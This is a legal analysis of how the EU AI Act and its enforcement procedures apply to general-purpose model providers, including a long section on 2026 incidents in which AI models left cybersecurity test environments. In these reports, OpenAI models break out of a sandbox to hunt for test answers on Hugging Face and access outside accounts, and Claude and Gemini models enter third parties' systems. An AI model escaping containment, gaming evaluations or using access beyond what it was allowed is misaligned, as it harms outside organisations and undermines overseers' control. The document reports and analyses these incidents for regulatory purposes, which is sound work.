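The open-source exemption covers only the documentation duties, and it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "open". The law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* that, to qualify, the developer must not charge for access, use, modification or distribution. Dual licensing, in which some users get the model free and others pay, counts as charging. A developer that lets anyone download a model but sells licences to large businesses would have to keep the full documentation.

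A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to summarise only the data it added. It should name the original model and link to that model's summary if there is one. An older model may not have a summary yet, so the public could learn about only the last stage of training and not the much larger first stage.

The August 2027 deadline for older models applies to summaries too. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has the lowest grades on the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, came out in December 2024, so its lack of detail is not yet a breach. Providers of these older models may also leave gaps if they no longer have the information or if finding it would take disproportionate effort. They must identify and justify each gap in the summary.

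## Do the requests reach incidents that happened during testing?

The Commission can probably ask OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, but its power to fine them for what happened is much less certain. Both companies were testing models when the models entered other organisations' systems, and the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model's release.

### What happened in the tests

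On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of the test answers. OpenAI had run the models without some of their usual safeguards to measure the most they could do. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI later described as an internal research prototype "never intended for public release". OpenAI also found that the models had accessed four accounts on other online services.

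The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model each entered one organisation's systems, though press reports often mention only one Anthropic model. The earliest incidents date from April. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third when it published its account.

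Unlike OpenAI's models, Anthropic's did not have to defeat a barrier. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Even if that is true, it may not help the company with a regulator. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections before the tests could have revealed the problem sooner, and a missed check is easier to call negligent than a failure to foresee an unknown software flaw.

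Other developers have an interest in how the law treats such cases. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### What the companies told the AI Office

Neither company's public account mentions the AI Office, but EU officials said in July that both companies had informed the Commission before publishing. OpenAI must therefore have informed the Commission by 21 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and published its account on 30 July, so it probably informed the Commission between those dates.

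OpenAI also filed an incident report about Hugging Face under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The report's date is not public, and it is unclear whether Anthropic filed a formal report or only briefed officials.

In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no report about a May incident involving RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent researchers had revealed the incident and said that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks on RubyGems and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

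News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident in Graz. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI did, but Euractiv wrote that it did not. Both accounts seem to be based on the same remarks by Regnier, so one outlet probably misunderstood him.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. A company may report an incident as a precaution, so the Hugging Face report does not show that OpenAI thinks the Act covers its tests.

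### What the Act exempts

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product enters the market.

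The exemption has two limits. First, companies must still follow other EU law during research and development, according to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A company that is exempt from the AI Act may therefore still have broken data protection rules.

Second, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This exclusion probably does not help the Commission, even though the models attacked real systems. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that the term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan to test their models on outsiders, so an accident fits this definition poorly.

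However, some duties for models with systemic risk begin before release. Article 55 expressly requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of such models. The European Commission adds in its questions and answers that providers must notify it when a model will pass the computing threshold, and must document training and testing. Its guidelines and the Code of Practice apply the systemic-risk duties throughout a model's life. The Commission told Soares that a model's life runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

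A company would reply that neither the non-binding guidelines nor the voluntary Code can extend the Act. If a court found that Article 2(8) excluded a test from the Act, signing the Code could not remove that exemption, although it might make the company's position look inconsistent.

### Does an escaped model count as "placed on the market"?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, gave Euronews the main argument against coverage. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", he said, adding that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent was put into service.

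A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU.

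The Act's wording favours Scannell. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it there "for distribution or use" in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI did not supply its prototype to anyone. The model attacked Hugging Face, but the company never received a copy or a chance to use it. The term "putting into service" does not help the Commission either, because it refers to an AI system's first use for its intended purpose.

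An effect on the EU market is also not enough by itself for the Act to apply. The nearest provision is Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign companies when the output of their AI system "is used in the Union". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this could cover a system run abroad if, for example, the developer's staff in the EU use the output. But the provision concerns systems rather than models, and a company whose servers are attacked by a model is not really using the model's output.

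The official's argument is stronger when judged by the law's purpose, which EU courts consider as well as its words. Tests that stay inside the laboratory cannot harm the public, so it makes sense to exempt them, but that reason no longer applies when a model gets out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" for escaped agents. But courts are usually more cautious about stretching a law's wording when the result is a fine, because a company should be able to know in advance what the law may punish.

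In early September, the Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. A recital partly supports this argument. It exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. However, the same recital excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping, and a test of hacking skills seems to fit that exclusion. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI had also used the prototype for everyday work, such as writing code for its products.

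Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, since the Commission and its official have at different times relied on internal use, a model's whole life cycle and effects on the EU market. A developer could not easily tell from these statements which tests the Act covers.

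### Does it matter which model escaped?

The exemption covers only testing before a model's release, so the answer may differ for each model.

| Model | What is known about its release | Does Article 2(8) cover the test? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Launched in July 2026 | Only if the test took place before the launch |
| OpenAI's prototype | Never meant for release | Probably, unless it counts as a version of a released model |
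| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's account does not compare test and release dates | Only if the test took place before the release |
| Anthropic's research model | Internal when Anthropic tested it | Probably, unless it counts as a version of a released model |

GPT-5.6 Sol gives the Commission its clearest link to the market. In *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance stresses that it is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider has duties under the Act. But Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 only earlier that month, and Küsters writes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI took about two months to notice its models' misbehaviour. Some of the testing may therefore have preceded the launch, so the AI Office needs the exact dates.

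OpenAI tested a version with fewer safeguards than the one it sells, but this probably does not matter, because the Commission considers different stages of a model's development to be the same model. The requests could therefore also reach an internal model that shares its main training run with a released one. But if OpenAI trained the prototype separately, the prototype would not count as released just because older OpenAI models are on the market.

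In its own questions and answers, the Commission describes the early duties as applying to models "intended for" the market. That wording makes it harder to argue that the duties covered OpenAI's prototype, which the company says it never intended to release. But the document is older than the guidelines, and the Commission may no longer want to limit the duties that way. A rule based on intention would also be easy to abuse, because a developer could call its most dangerous model a research prototype and decide later whether to sell it.

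### Failing to assess the risks of research

Stanciuc reports a narrower theory from Bloomberg's sources, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research, even though the Act exempts research itself.

This theory has the best basis in the text, because Article 55 mentions development and Article 2(8) does not specify how the two provisions fit together. If the exemption in Article 2(8) covered everything before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little meaning. A court could apply both provisions by letting companies experiment freely but requiring them to have assessed the risks of that work by the time they release the model.

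On that reading, the Commission could argue that OpenAI sold GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU without properly assessing the risk that the model would break out of a test. It would not need to argue that an escape is a kind of market release. It would still have to show what was wrong with the assessment, since a model can escape despite a careful one. The argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market.

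Lawyers also disagree about whether the companies had to report the incidents. Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face case probably falls outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the duty applies to providers of models on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

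The reporting duty refers to providers and serious incidents, without distinguishing between tests and ordinary use. OpenAI was already a provider when the incident happened, and one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, so Bastians and Herbosch probably have the better argument in this case. Küsters is more persuasive about a future escape that involves only an unreleased model. He points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations, and he wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report accidents in testing.

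### Asking questions and imposing fines

The Commission can ask about an incident during testing as long as the question is necessary for assessing compliance. To impose a fine, it must establish that the Act applied to the test and that the company broke the Act.

The Commission often cannot know whether the exemption applies until it has asked. It needs to know when each test took place, whether the model was on the EU market at the time and where the affected systems were, and the developer has most of that information. The request is still lawful if the answers show that the Act did not cover a test.

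Many of the questions also concern models that are certainly on the market. A company may use the same sandboxes, monitoring and security staff for its released and unreleased models, so a failure in one test can reveal a weakness that affects both. A question that concerned only a prototype with no connection to a released model would be the hardest to justify. A start-up that has never placed a model on the market would have an even stronger objection, because it isn't yet a provider and Article 91 covers only providers.

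A company that believes a test is exempt should say so in its reply, because omitting the test without explanation could lead to a fine even if the test broke no rule.

The dates also make fines harder to impose, because the known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. A company could argue that a fine for its conduct in the spring would be retroactive. The Commission could weaken that argument by basing the fine on failures that continued after August, such as a risk assessment that the company never corrected.

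### How a court could settle the dispute

The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has the final say, and a case could reach it in several ways. The most likely is through a fine, which OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge before the General Court. That court could cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, including the meaning of Article 2(8).

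A company could also challenge a legally binding request for information in court. But the judges might decide only whether the questions were necessary and leave the scope of the exemption open. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied to the Commission's questions, which makes a challenge less likely.

The third way is through a national court. If a European customer of Hugging Face sued OpenAI and the case depended on whether the Act covered the test, the national judge could ask the Court of Justice to interpret the Act. An American case would not help. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the breach, but under Californian hacking law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

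Any of these routes could take years. EU lawmakers could settle the question for future incidents by amending Article 2(8). Lagodinsky says they would need to update the Act if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. When a journalist asked in September about proposals to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

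## How does a request differ from a formal investigation, and what can follow it?

The Commission uses a request for information to collect facts, and sending one does not accuse the company of wrongdoing. It opens formal proceedings when it is considering a fine. Before imposing one, it must set out its case in writing, give the company access to the evidence and let it reply. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have these rights of defence in early December 2026, because the Commission had only sent them requests and had not made a case against them.

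The table compares a request and a formal investigation with the informal contacts that often come first and with a model evaluation, in which the AI Office tests a model itself.

| | Informal dialogue | Request for information | Model evaluation | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any question about compliance | Need for documents or facts | Insufficient information, or a possible systemic risk | Conduct that Article 101 allows the Commission to fine |
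| Who decides | AI Office | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board | Commission |
| Company's rights | Few formal rights | A stated purpose and deadline; can ask for more time | Stated reasons for access; can object to the experts | Preliminary findings, written reply, access to the file |
| Publicity | Usually none | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No express duty to announce the opening |
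| Possible result | Voluntary changes, or a formal request | No action, more questions or any later step | Orders to reduce a risk, or evidence for a fine | A fine, or a decision to close the case |

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office regards "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as "a first tool of choice" and planned to continue or even intensify them after August 2026. It may use its formal powers when those dialogues are not sufficient.

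Some news reports have blurred the difference between a request and an investigation. In the headline of Constantin's October article, the EU "investigates" OpenAI and Anthropic, but the text describes requests for information. Punto Informatico's headline, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* ("European Commission launches investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI"), is more misleading because it suggests that the Commission had formally opened a case.

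### What the Commission can do before opening proceedings

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 sets out the rules for proceedings. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the Commission took comments on a draft between 12 March and 9 April. The regulation covers only providers of general-purpose models, whereas the October draft concerns AI systems.

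Article 5 of the European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission use all its supervisory powers over model providers without opening proceedings. It could send repeated information requests, test a model and even order its withdrawal. It has to open proceedings only if it wants to impose a fine.

The Commission therefore gains no new investigative powers by opening proceedings, but it does signal to the company and the public that a fine is a real possibility. It must also end the case with a formal decision, whereas after a request it can simply stop asking questions.

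In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. There must also be a risk of serious damage to health, or an urgent safety or other public interest reason covered by the Act. For example, if people were using a newly released model to attack hospitals, the Commission could act before finishing an investigation.

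A company might challenge the legal basis for such an order. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, and Article 101 allows the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings. A power to block a product is arguably more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only describes how to do this quickly. The Commission would probably be safer citing Article 93 as well, especially because Article 101 allows fines for ignoring an Article 93 measure but does not mention interim measures.

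### Opening and closing proceedings

The regulation does not specify how strong the Commission's suspicion must be before it opens proceedings. The suspected conduct only has to be of a kind listed in Article 101, such as breaking the Act's rules for providers or giving misleading information. The Commission also has no deadline for finishing a case, apart from the general time limit for imposing a fine.

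A company probably cannot challenge the Commission's opening of proceedings in court. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that opening a procedure and stating the Commission's objections are preparatory steps. The company has to wait for the final decision, and can then raise any errors in the earlier steps. The same reasoning should apply to the AI Act, because opening proceedings under it also does not establish that the company is guilty.

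If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. If the case started with a complaint from a downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI system on someone else's model, the Commission must let that company comment before closing the case.

The Commission can reopen a closed case because of misleading information, or if the company breaks a binding commitment, agreed measures do not work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The last ground could matter a great deal because a developer can give an old model new tools or people can find new ways to misuse it.

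### How a company defends itself

A company gains most of its rights when it receives the preliminary findings, the Commission's written provisional case. It cannot see the Commission's file before then. Between the opening of a formal investigation and the findings, which could be many months apart, the company is in much the same position as one that has received only a request.

#### The written reply

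The company must have at least 21 days to respond to the findings. If it received them on Monday 1 March 2027, the period would start on 2 March, and the deadline could fall as early as 22 March. The Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

The reply can be up to 50 pages, with no more than 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count toward the page limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The company may write in any official EU language. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading.

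These limits are tight for a case about whether a developer properly assessed the risks of a frontier model. The company gets access to the file only after the findings arrive, so it has to read the file and write its reply in the same few weeks. In EU competition cases, companies get at least four weeks and can ask for an oral hearing. The AI Act regulation does not mention such a hearing. However, the Commission may set a longer deadline from the start or extend it on request. A court might well annul a fine if the company had too little time to answer a large and technical case.

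#### Access to the file

The company can see every document mentioned in the preliminary findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, but they must not show it to the company. Nobody on the company's side has a right to see the internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the Scientific Panel.

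Suppose Hugging Face voluntarily gave the Commission its server logs for a case against OpenAI, thereby agreeing that the Commission may grant access to them under these rules. OpenAI's outside experts could read the full logs. If they found that the logs contradicted OpenAI's own records, they could not simply ask OpenAI's engineers to explain the difference. They would have one week from receiving access to ask the Commission for a version the engineers could see, and would have to show that it was indispensable to the defence.

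The restriction makes it harder for a company to use its own expertise, which is probably greater than that of any outsider it can hire. But it makes victims and competitors more willing to help the Commission, since an AI developer could learn a lot from another company's security records.

The company may use what it learns from the file only in the proceedings and in related cases about the AI Act. So OpenAI could not use Hugging Face's logs to defend itself in the Californian lawsuit over the breach. An outside expert who takes a job with the company within three years of the investigation ending must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

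#### Disputes over secrets

Anyone whose documents are in the file may have to explain why each one is confidential and supply a redacted version. If the Commission disagrees or thinks disclosure matters more than confidentiality, it must give notice that it plans to disclose the document and allow one week for objections. If it receives an objection, it can adopt a reasoned decision to disclose, but must then wait at least another week before disclosing the document, so that its owner has time to ask a court to intervene.

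### When the time limit for a fine runs out

If a breach is continuing, the five-year limit for imposing a fine starts when the breach ends. If a developer should have published a training-data summary in September 2025 but did so only in October 2027, the five years would run from October 2027. The period restarts if the Commission opens proceedings or requests access to a model.

It is less clear whether every routine letter restarts the period. Under the regulation, a request for information does so only if the Commission sends it to investigate conduct that it could fine. The autumn questions about escaped models plainly meet that condition. A company that received a general compliance check in August could argue that the Commission was not yet investigating any particular conduct.

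Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it. This period restarts when the Commission takes steps to enforce payment, and it pauses while the Commission gives the company time to pay or a court suspends the fine.

### No action or more questions

Many replies will probably have no publicly visible result. Neither Article 91 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to tell a company that its answer is satisfactory. If a company hears nothing for six months, the AI Office may be satisfied with its reply or may not have read it yet.

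The Commission can also send more questions, as it did to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. The Act does not limit the number of requests, but the Commission must be able to justify each one.

New information from outsiders can revive its interest in a company. The Future of Life Institute describes three groups that can prompt the Commission to act:

- **Downstream providers** can file a reasoned complaint. They receive documentation about the model and see how it behaves in their products, so they may notice problems that the developer has not reported.
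- **National authorities** can ask the Commission to use its powers when this is necessary for their own work, such as an investigation of a recruitment tool that depends on a large model.
- **The Scientific Panel** can send a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level if a majority of its members agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

Ordinary users do not have the same right to complain about a model's provider. They can complain to a national authority, which, the Institute argues, could then ask the Commission to act. The Institute acknowledges that this reading still needs to be confirmed in practice.

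### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it obtained by request is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk category to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. In both cases it must consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's approval.

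A complete reply can make an evaluation less likely. If a model poses no systemic risk and its provider answers every question fully, the AI Office has no grounds to test it. The Office can still test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if the reply is complete.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an application programming interface (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". The implementing regulation goes into much more detail. The Commission may ask for:

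- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own staff have;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model.

Article 92 does not mention weights, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad, and an evaluator cannot examine some of a model's inner workings without its weights. A provider would have a stronger case in objecting that the Commission asked for more than it needed, since the access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. To find out whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, for example, the AI Office may need a version without safeguards, but it would rarely need a copy of the weights.

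The Commission must give its reasons when it requests access, which Article 91 does not require for a request for information. It must also set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing. Before the Commission requests access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its own tests and safeguards.

The provider may not hamper the evaluation with technical limits, such as a connection too slow for thousands of tests. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could learn which questions the AI Office asks and train its next model to answer them well.

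The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with the company, and whether they have had contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically exclude an expert. This may be unavoidable because, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and many of them probably work for the developers. The Commission would have an obvious reason to look closely at Irregular, which ran the environment for Anthropic's tests.

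A provider can submit reasons why it considers an expert unsuitable, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if those reasons "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. Suspicion that the expert favours a competitor would not be enough.

### Ordering the company to act

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission can ask a provider to do where this is "necessary and appropriate":

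| Measure | Condition in Article 93 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | No extra condition | Publish a missing training-data summary |
| Reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | Add safeguards against help with cyberattacks |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No extra condition | Stop offering the model in the EU |

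The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request under Article 93. The Future of Life Institute notes that the article itself does not oblige providers to comply, but links the fine to their general duty to cooperate with the Commission.

The first row does not include Article 55, which covers systemic risks. This could make it harder for the Commission to deal with the summer's incidents. If it concluded from the written answers that a company's sandboxes were too weak, it could not order the company to comply with Article 55 in the way it can order a company to provide a missing summary. The AI Office would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern before it could require better sandboxes to reduce a risk.

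The Commission could try to avoid this problem by restricting sales of the model until the company fixed its sandboxes. It could also negotiate, or open proceedings and use the prospect of a fine as pressure. But if it wants to order specific safety improvements, testing the model is the clearest legal route.

Strangely, the AI Act requires an evaluation before the Commission orders a company to reduce a risk, but not before it orders a recall. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary, and EU courts require such measures to be proportionate. A company could argue that the Commission should have tested the model before withdrawing it from millions of users. A recall without an evaluation would probably be defensible only if other evidence had already made the danger obvious.

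The Commission's strongest power is to have a model withdrawn or recalled, but the AI Act defines those terms only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it aims to get it back from users or disable it. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can achieve both results by cutting off access from the EU. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can stop distributing new copies but cannot reliably disable existing ones, so the power is less effective.

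Companies have procedural rights even if no proceedings are open. *Article 94*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, a general law on product safety checks. That article, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company without delay and explain how to challenge it. The authority must also hear the company before acting, normally allowing at least ten working days. In an urgent case it can act immediately, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

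### Promises instead of orders

A provider can sometimes end the matter by promising to change. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with it. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by changing their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. OpenAI could, for example, promise to have outsiders check every test environment before running a hacking test. The Commission would get the improvement sooner than by fighting over a fine in court, and would not have to prove that the AI Act covered the original test.

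The drawback is that nobody would learn whether the company had broken the law, or how the Commission interprets the rules. Other developers would have less guidance, and the dispute about testing would remain unresolved. Christoph also warns that providers would conclude from vague promises that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them.

Article 93 offers this route only for systemic risks, so a developer cannot use it to settle a case over a missing copyright policy. The developer can still adopt a policy and hope that the Commission drops the case.

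It is uncertain whether the Commission could fine a company just for breaking a commitment. Article 101 mentions failure to comply with a measure that the Commission "requested", but a commitment comes from the company. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings and seek a fine for the original breach, but that would take longer and the Commission would have to prove the breach.

### How large a fine can be

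Article 101 allows fines for breaking the relevant rules, mishandling a request for information, ignoring a measure or refusing access for an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute thinks the "relevant" rules probably include procedural duties, such as appointing an EU representative or telling the Commission that a model has passed the computing threshold.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million.

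| Annual worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million |

For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion. That assumes the whole group's turnover counts, but Article 101 refers only to the provider's turnover, so a subsidiary that develops a model might argue for a lower limit. The Commission would probably reply that this would let a parent company reduce its fines by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

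For fast-growing companies, the year used to measure turnover could affect the maximum fine as much as the percentage does. In competition cases, the "preceding year" is the one before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies under the AI Act and a developer's turnover grows from €10 billion to €20 billion during a long investigation, its maximum fine doubles from €300 million to €600 million.

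These figures are maximums, and the Commission has no clear power to add daily penalties. It has not yet fined a model provider, so no precedent shows how close to the maximum it will go. According to the Commission's consolidated text of Article 101, it must take account of any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A company that followed most of the Code and missed one deadline should therefore expect a fine well below the maximum.

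### No lower limit for small companies

Small developers of AI models do not get the lower cap on fines that the AI Act gives small companies elsewhere. Under Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company is the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) described the plan to extend such reductions to small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger. Lawwwing explains that the lower amount now applies to these mid-cap companies for general breaches and for supplying incorrect information, but not for banned AI practices.

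Article 101 has no "lower amount" rule, so the maximum fine for a start-up with an annual turnover of €10 million is €15 million. With that rule, the maximum would be €300,000.

The difference may be an oversight, or lawmakers may have assumed that only large companies would train general-purpose models, though smaller developers such as Pleias also do. In practice, a small company's main protection is the requirement that fines be proportionate. The Commission would struggle to justify bankrupting a start-up over a late document, but the start-up cannot rely on a fixed limit when estimating its risk.

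### Review by the Court of Justice

The EU courts can change the amount of a fine. If a company challenges another kind of Commission decision, such as a recall or a demand for access to its model, the courts can annul the decision if it was unlawful, but cannot replace it with their own. After an annulment, the Commission would have to decide whether to issue a new decision.

Challenging a decision in court does not automatically suspend it. A company that wants to keep selling a recalled model during the case must ask for an interim order and show that it has a serious argument and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales alone are often not enough, because money can usually compensate for them later. A developer ordered to hand over its weights might have a better case, because a later judgment cannot erase what an evaluator has learned from them. A company challenging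 a fine can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying during the case.

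## What followed earlier requests under the Digital Services Act?

The Commission sent its first information request under the DSA in October 2023, to the social network X. By early December 2026 it had questioned 23 online services, opened formal proceedings against 12 of them and fined three. It issued each fine between 23 and 32 months after its first request to the service.

The requests went to what the DSA calls very large online platforms and search engines. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these are services that 10 percent of the EU's population visit every month, and that the Commission enforces the DSA against them. The platforms include social networks, marketplaces and pornography sites. Several of the cases below depend on whether the operators met their duty to assess and reduce risks.

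### How many requests the Commission has sent

The European Commission publishes a table of its actions against each service, which it last updated on 6 November 2026. The table contains 76 requests, including both simple and binding ones. This total counts each service separately, so a letter about both Facebook and Instagram counts as two requests. If each company counts only once per day, however many of its services the Commission asked about, the total is 62.

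| Outcome by early December 2026 | Services | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| At least one request | 23 | The 12 below, plus Amazon, App Store, Bing, Google Maps, Google Play, Google Search, Google Shopping, LinkedIn, Pinterest, YouTube and Zalando |
| Formal proceedings | 12 | AliExpress, Booking.com, Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub, Shein, Snapchat, Stripchat, Temu, TikTok, X, XVideos |
| Preliminary findings | 8 | AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram, Pornhub, Stripchat, Temu, TikTok, X |
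| Binding commitments | 4 | AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok |
| Fine | 3 | AliExpress, Temu, X |

*A service can appear in several rows. The outcomes include announcements made after 6 November.*

The three fines add up to €870 million. None of them was for a bad answer to a request.

The Commission sent 15 of the 76 requests in the last three months of 2023, 50 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. The table lists none for 2026, probably because the Commission no longer announces most of its requests. It is unlikely to have stopped sending them, since it opened four new investigations that year and normally gathers evidence through further requests. The count therefore includes only requests that the Commission chose to make public.

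The table also has mistakes. It omits a request to X on 19 September 2025, although *DSA tracker #7*, an issue of a newsletter on EU digital law, quotes a Commission statement about it. It also lists an October 2025 request about protecting children under Google Search, but the Commission's announcement that day named Google Play. These errors do not affect the number of services or the outcomes, but the true number of requests is at least 77.

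### How long each step takes

| Step | Services | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request to proceedings | 12 | 2 months (X) | 9 months | 33 months (Booking.com) |
| Proceedings to first preliminary findings | 8 | 7 months (X) | 12 months | 18 months (Facebook, Instagram) |
| First preliminary findings to fine | 3 | 10 months (Temu) | 13 months (AliExpress) | 17 months (X) |
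| First request to fine | 3 | 23 months (Temu) | 26 months (X) | 32 months (AliExpress) |

With so few services, adding or removing one can change the medians considerably. Facebook and Instagram have the same owner and the same dates, and counting them as one service raises the first median from 9 months to more than 11. The medians also leave out every service that has not reached the next step, so they will rise if the slower cases reach it.

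The first request can also have little to do with the later case. Booking.com received its first request in January 2024, when the Commission wrote to many companies about researchers' access to data. In September 2025 the Commission asked Booking.com about financial scams, and in October 2026 it opened proceedings against the company over fraudulent listings and phishing. The relevant wait was the 13 months after the request about scams, rather than the 33 months after the first request.

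The Commission opened proceedings a median of about 75 days after its most recent request. It opened its case against Temu only 20 days after sending the second request. But a company cannot know at the time whether a request will be the last before proceedings. YouTube received its fifth request in October 2025, and more than a year later the Commission had not opened proceedings against it.

### Which requests lead to proceedings

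About half of the services that received a request later faced proceedings, but the share was much higher among those the Commission first questioned individually or in groups of two or three. Of these 15 services, 11 later faced proceedings. The other eight received their first request on 18 January 2024, when the Commission wrote to 17 services at once. Only one of the eight, Booking.com, has faced proceedings since.

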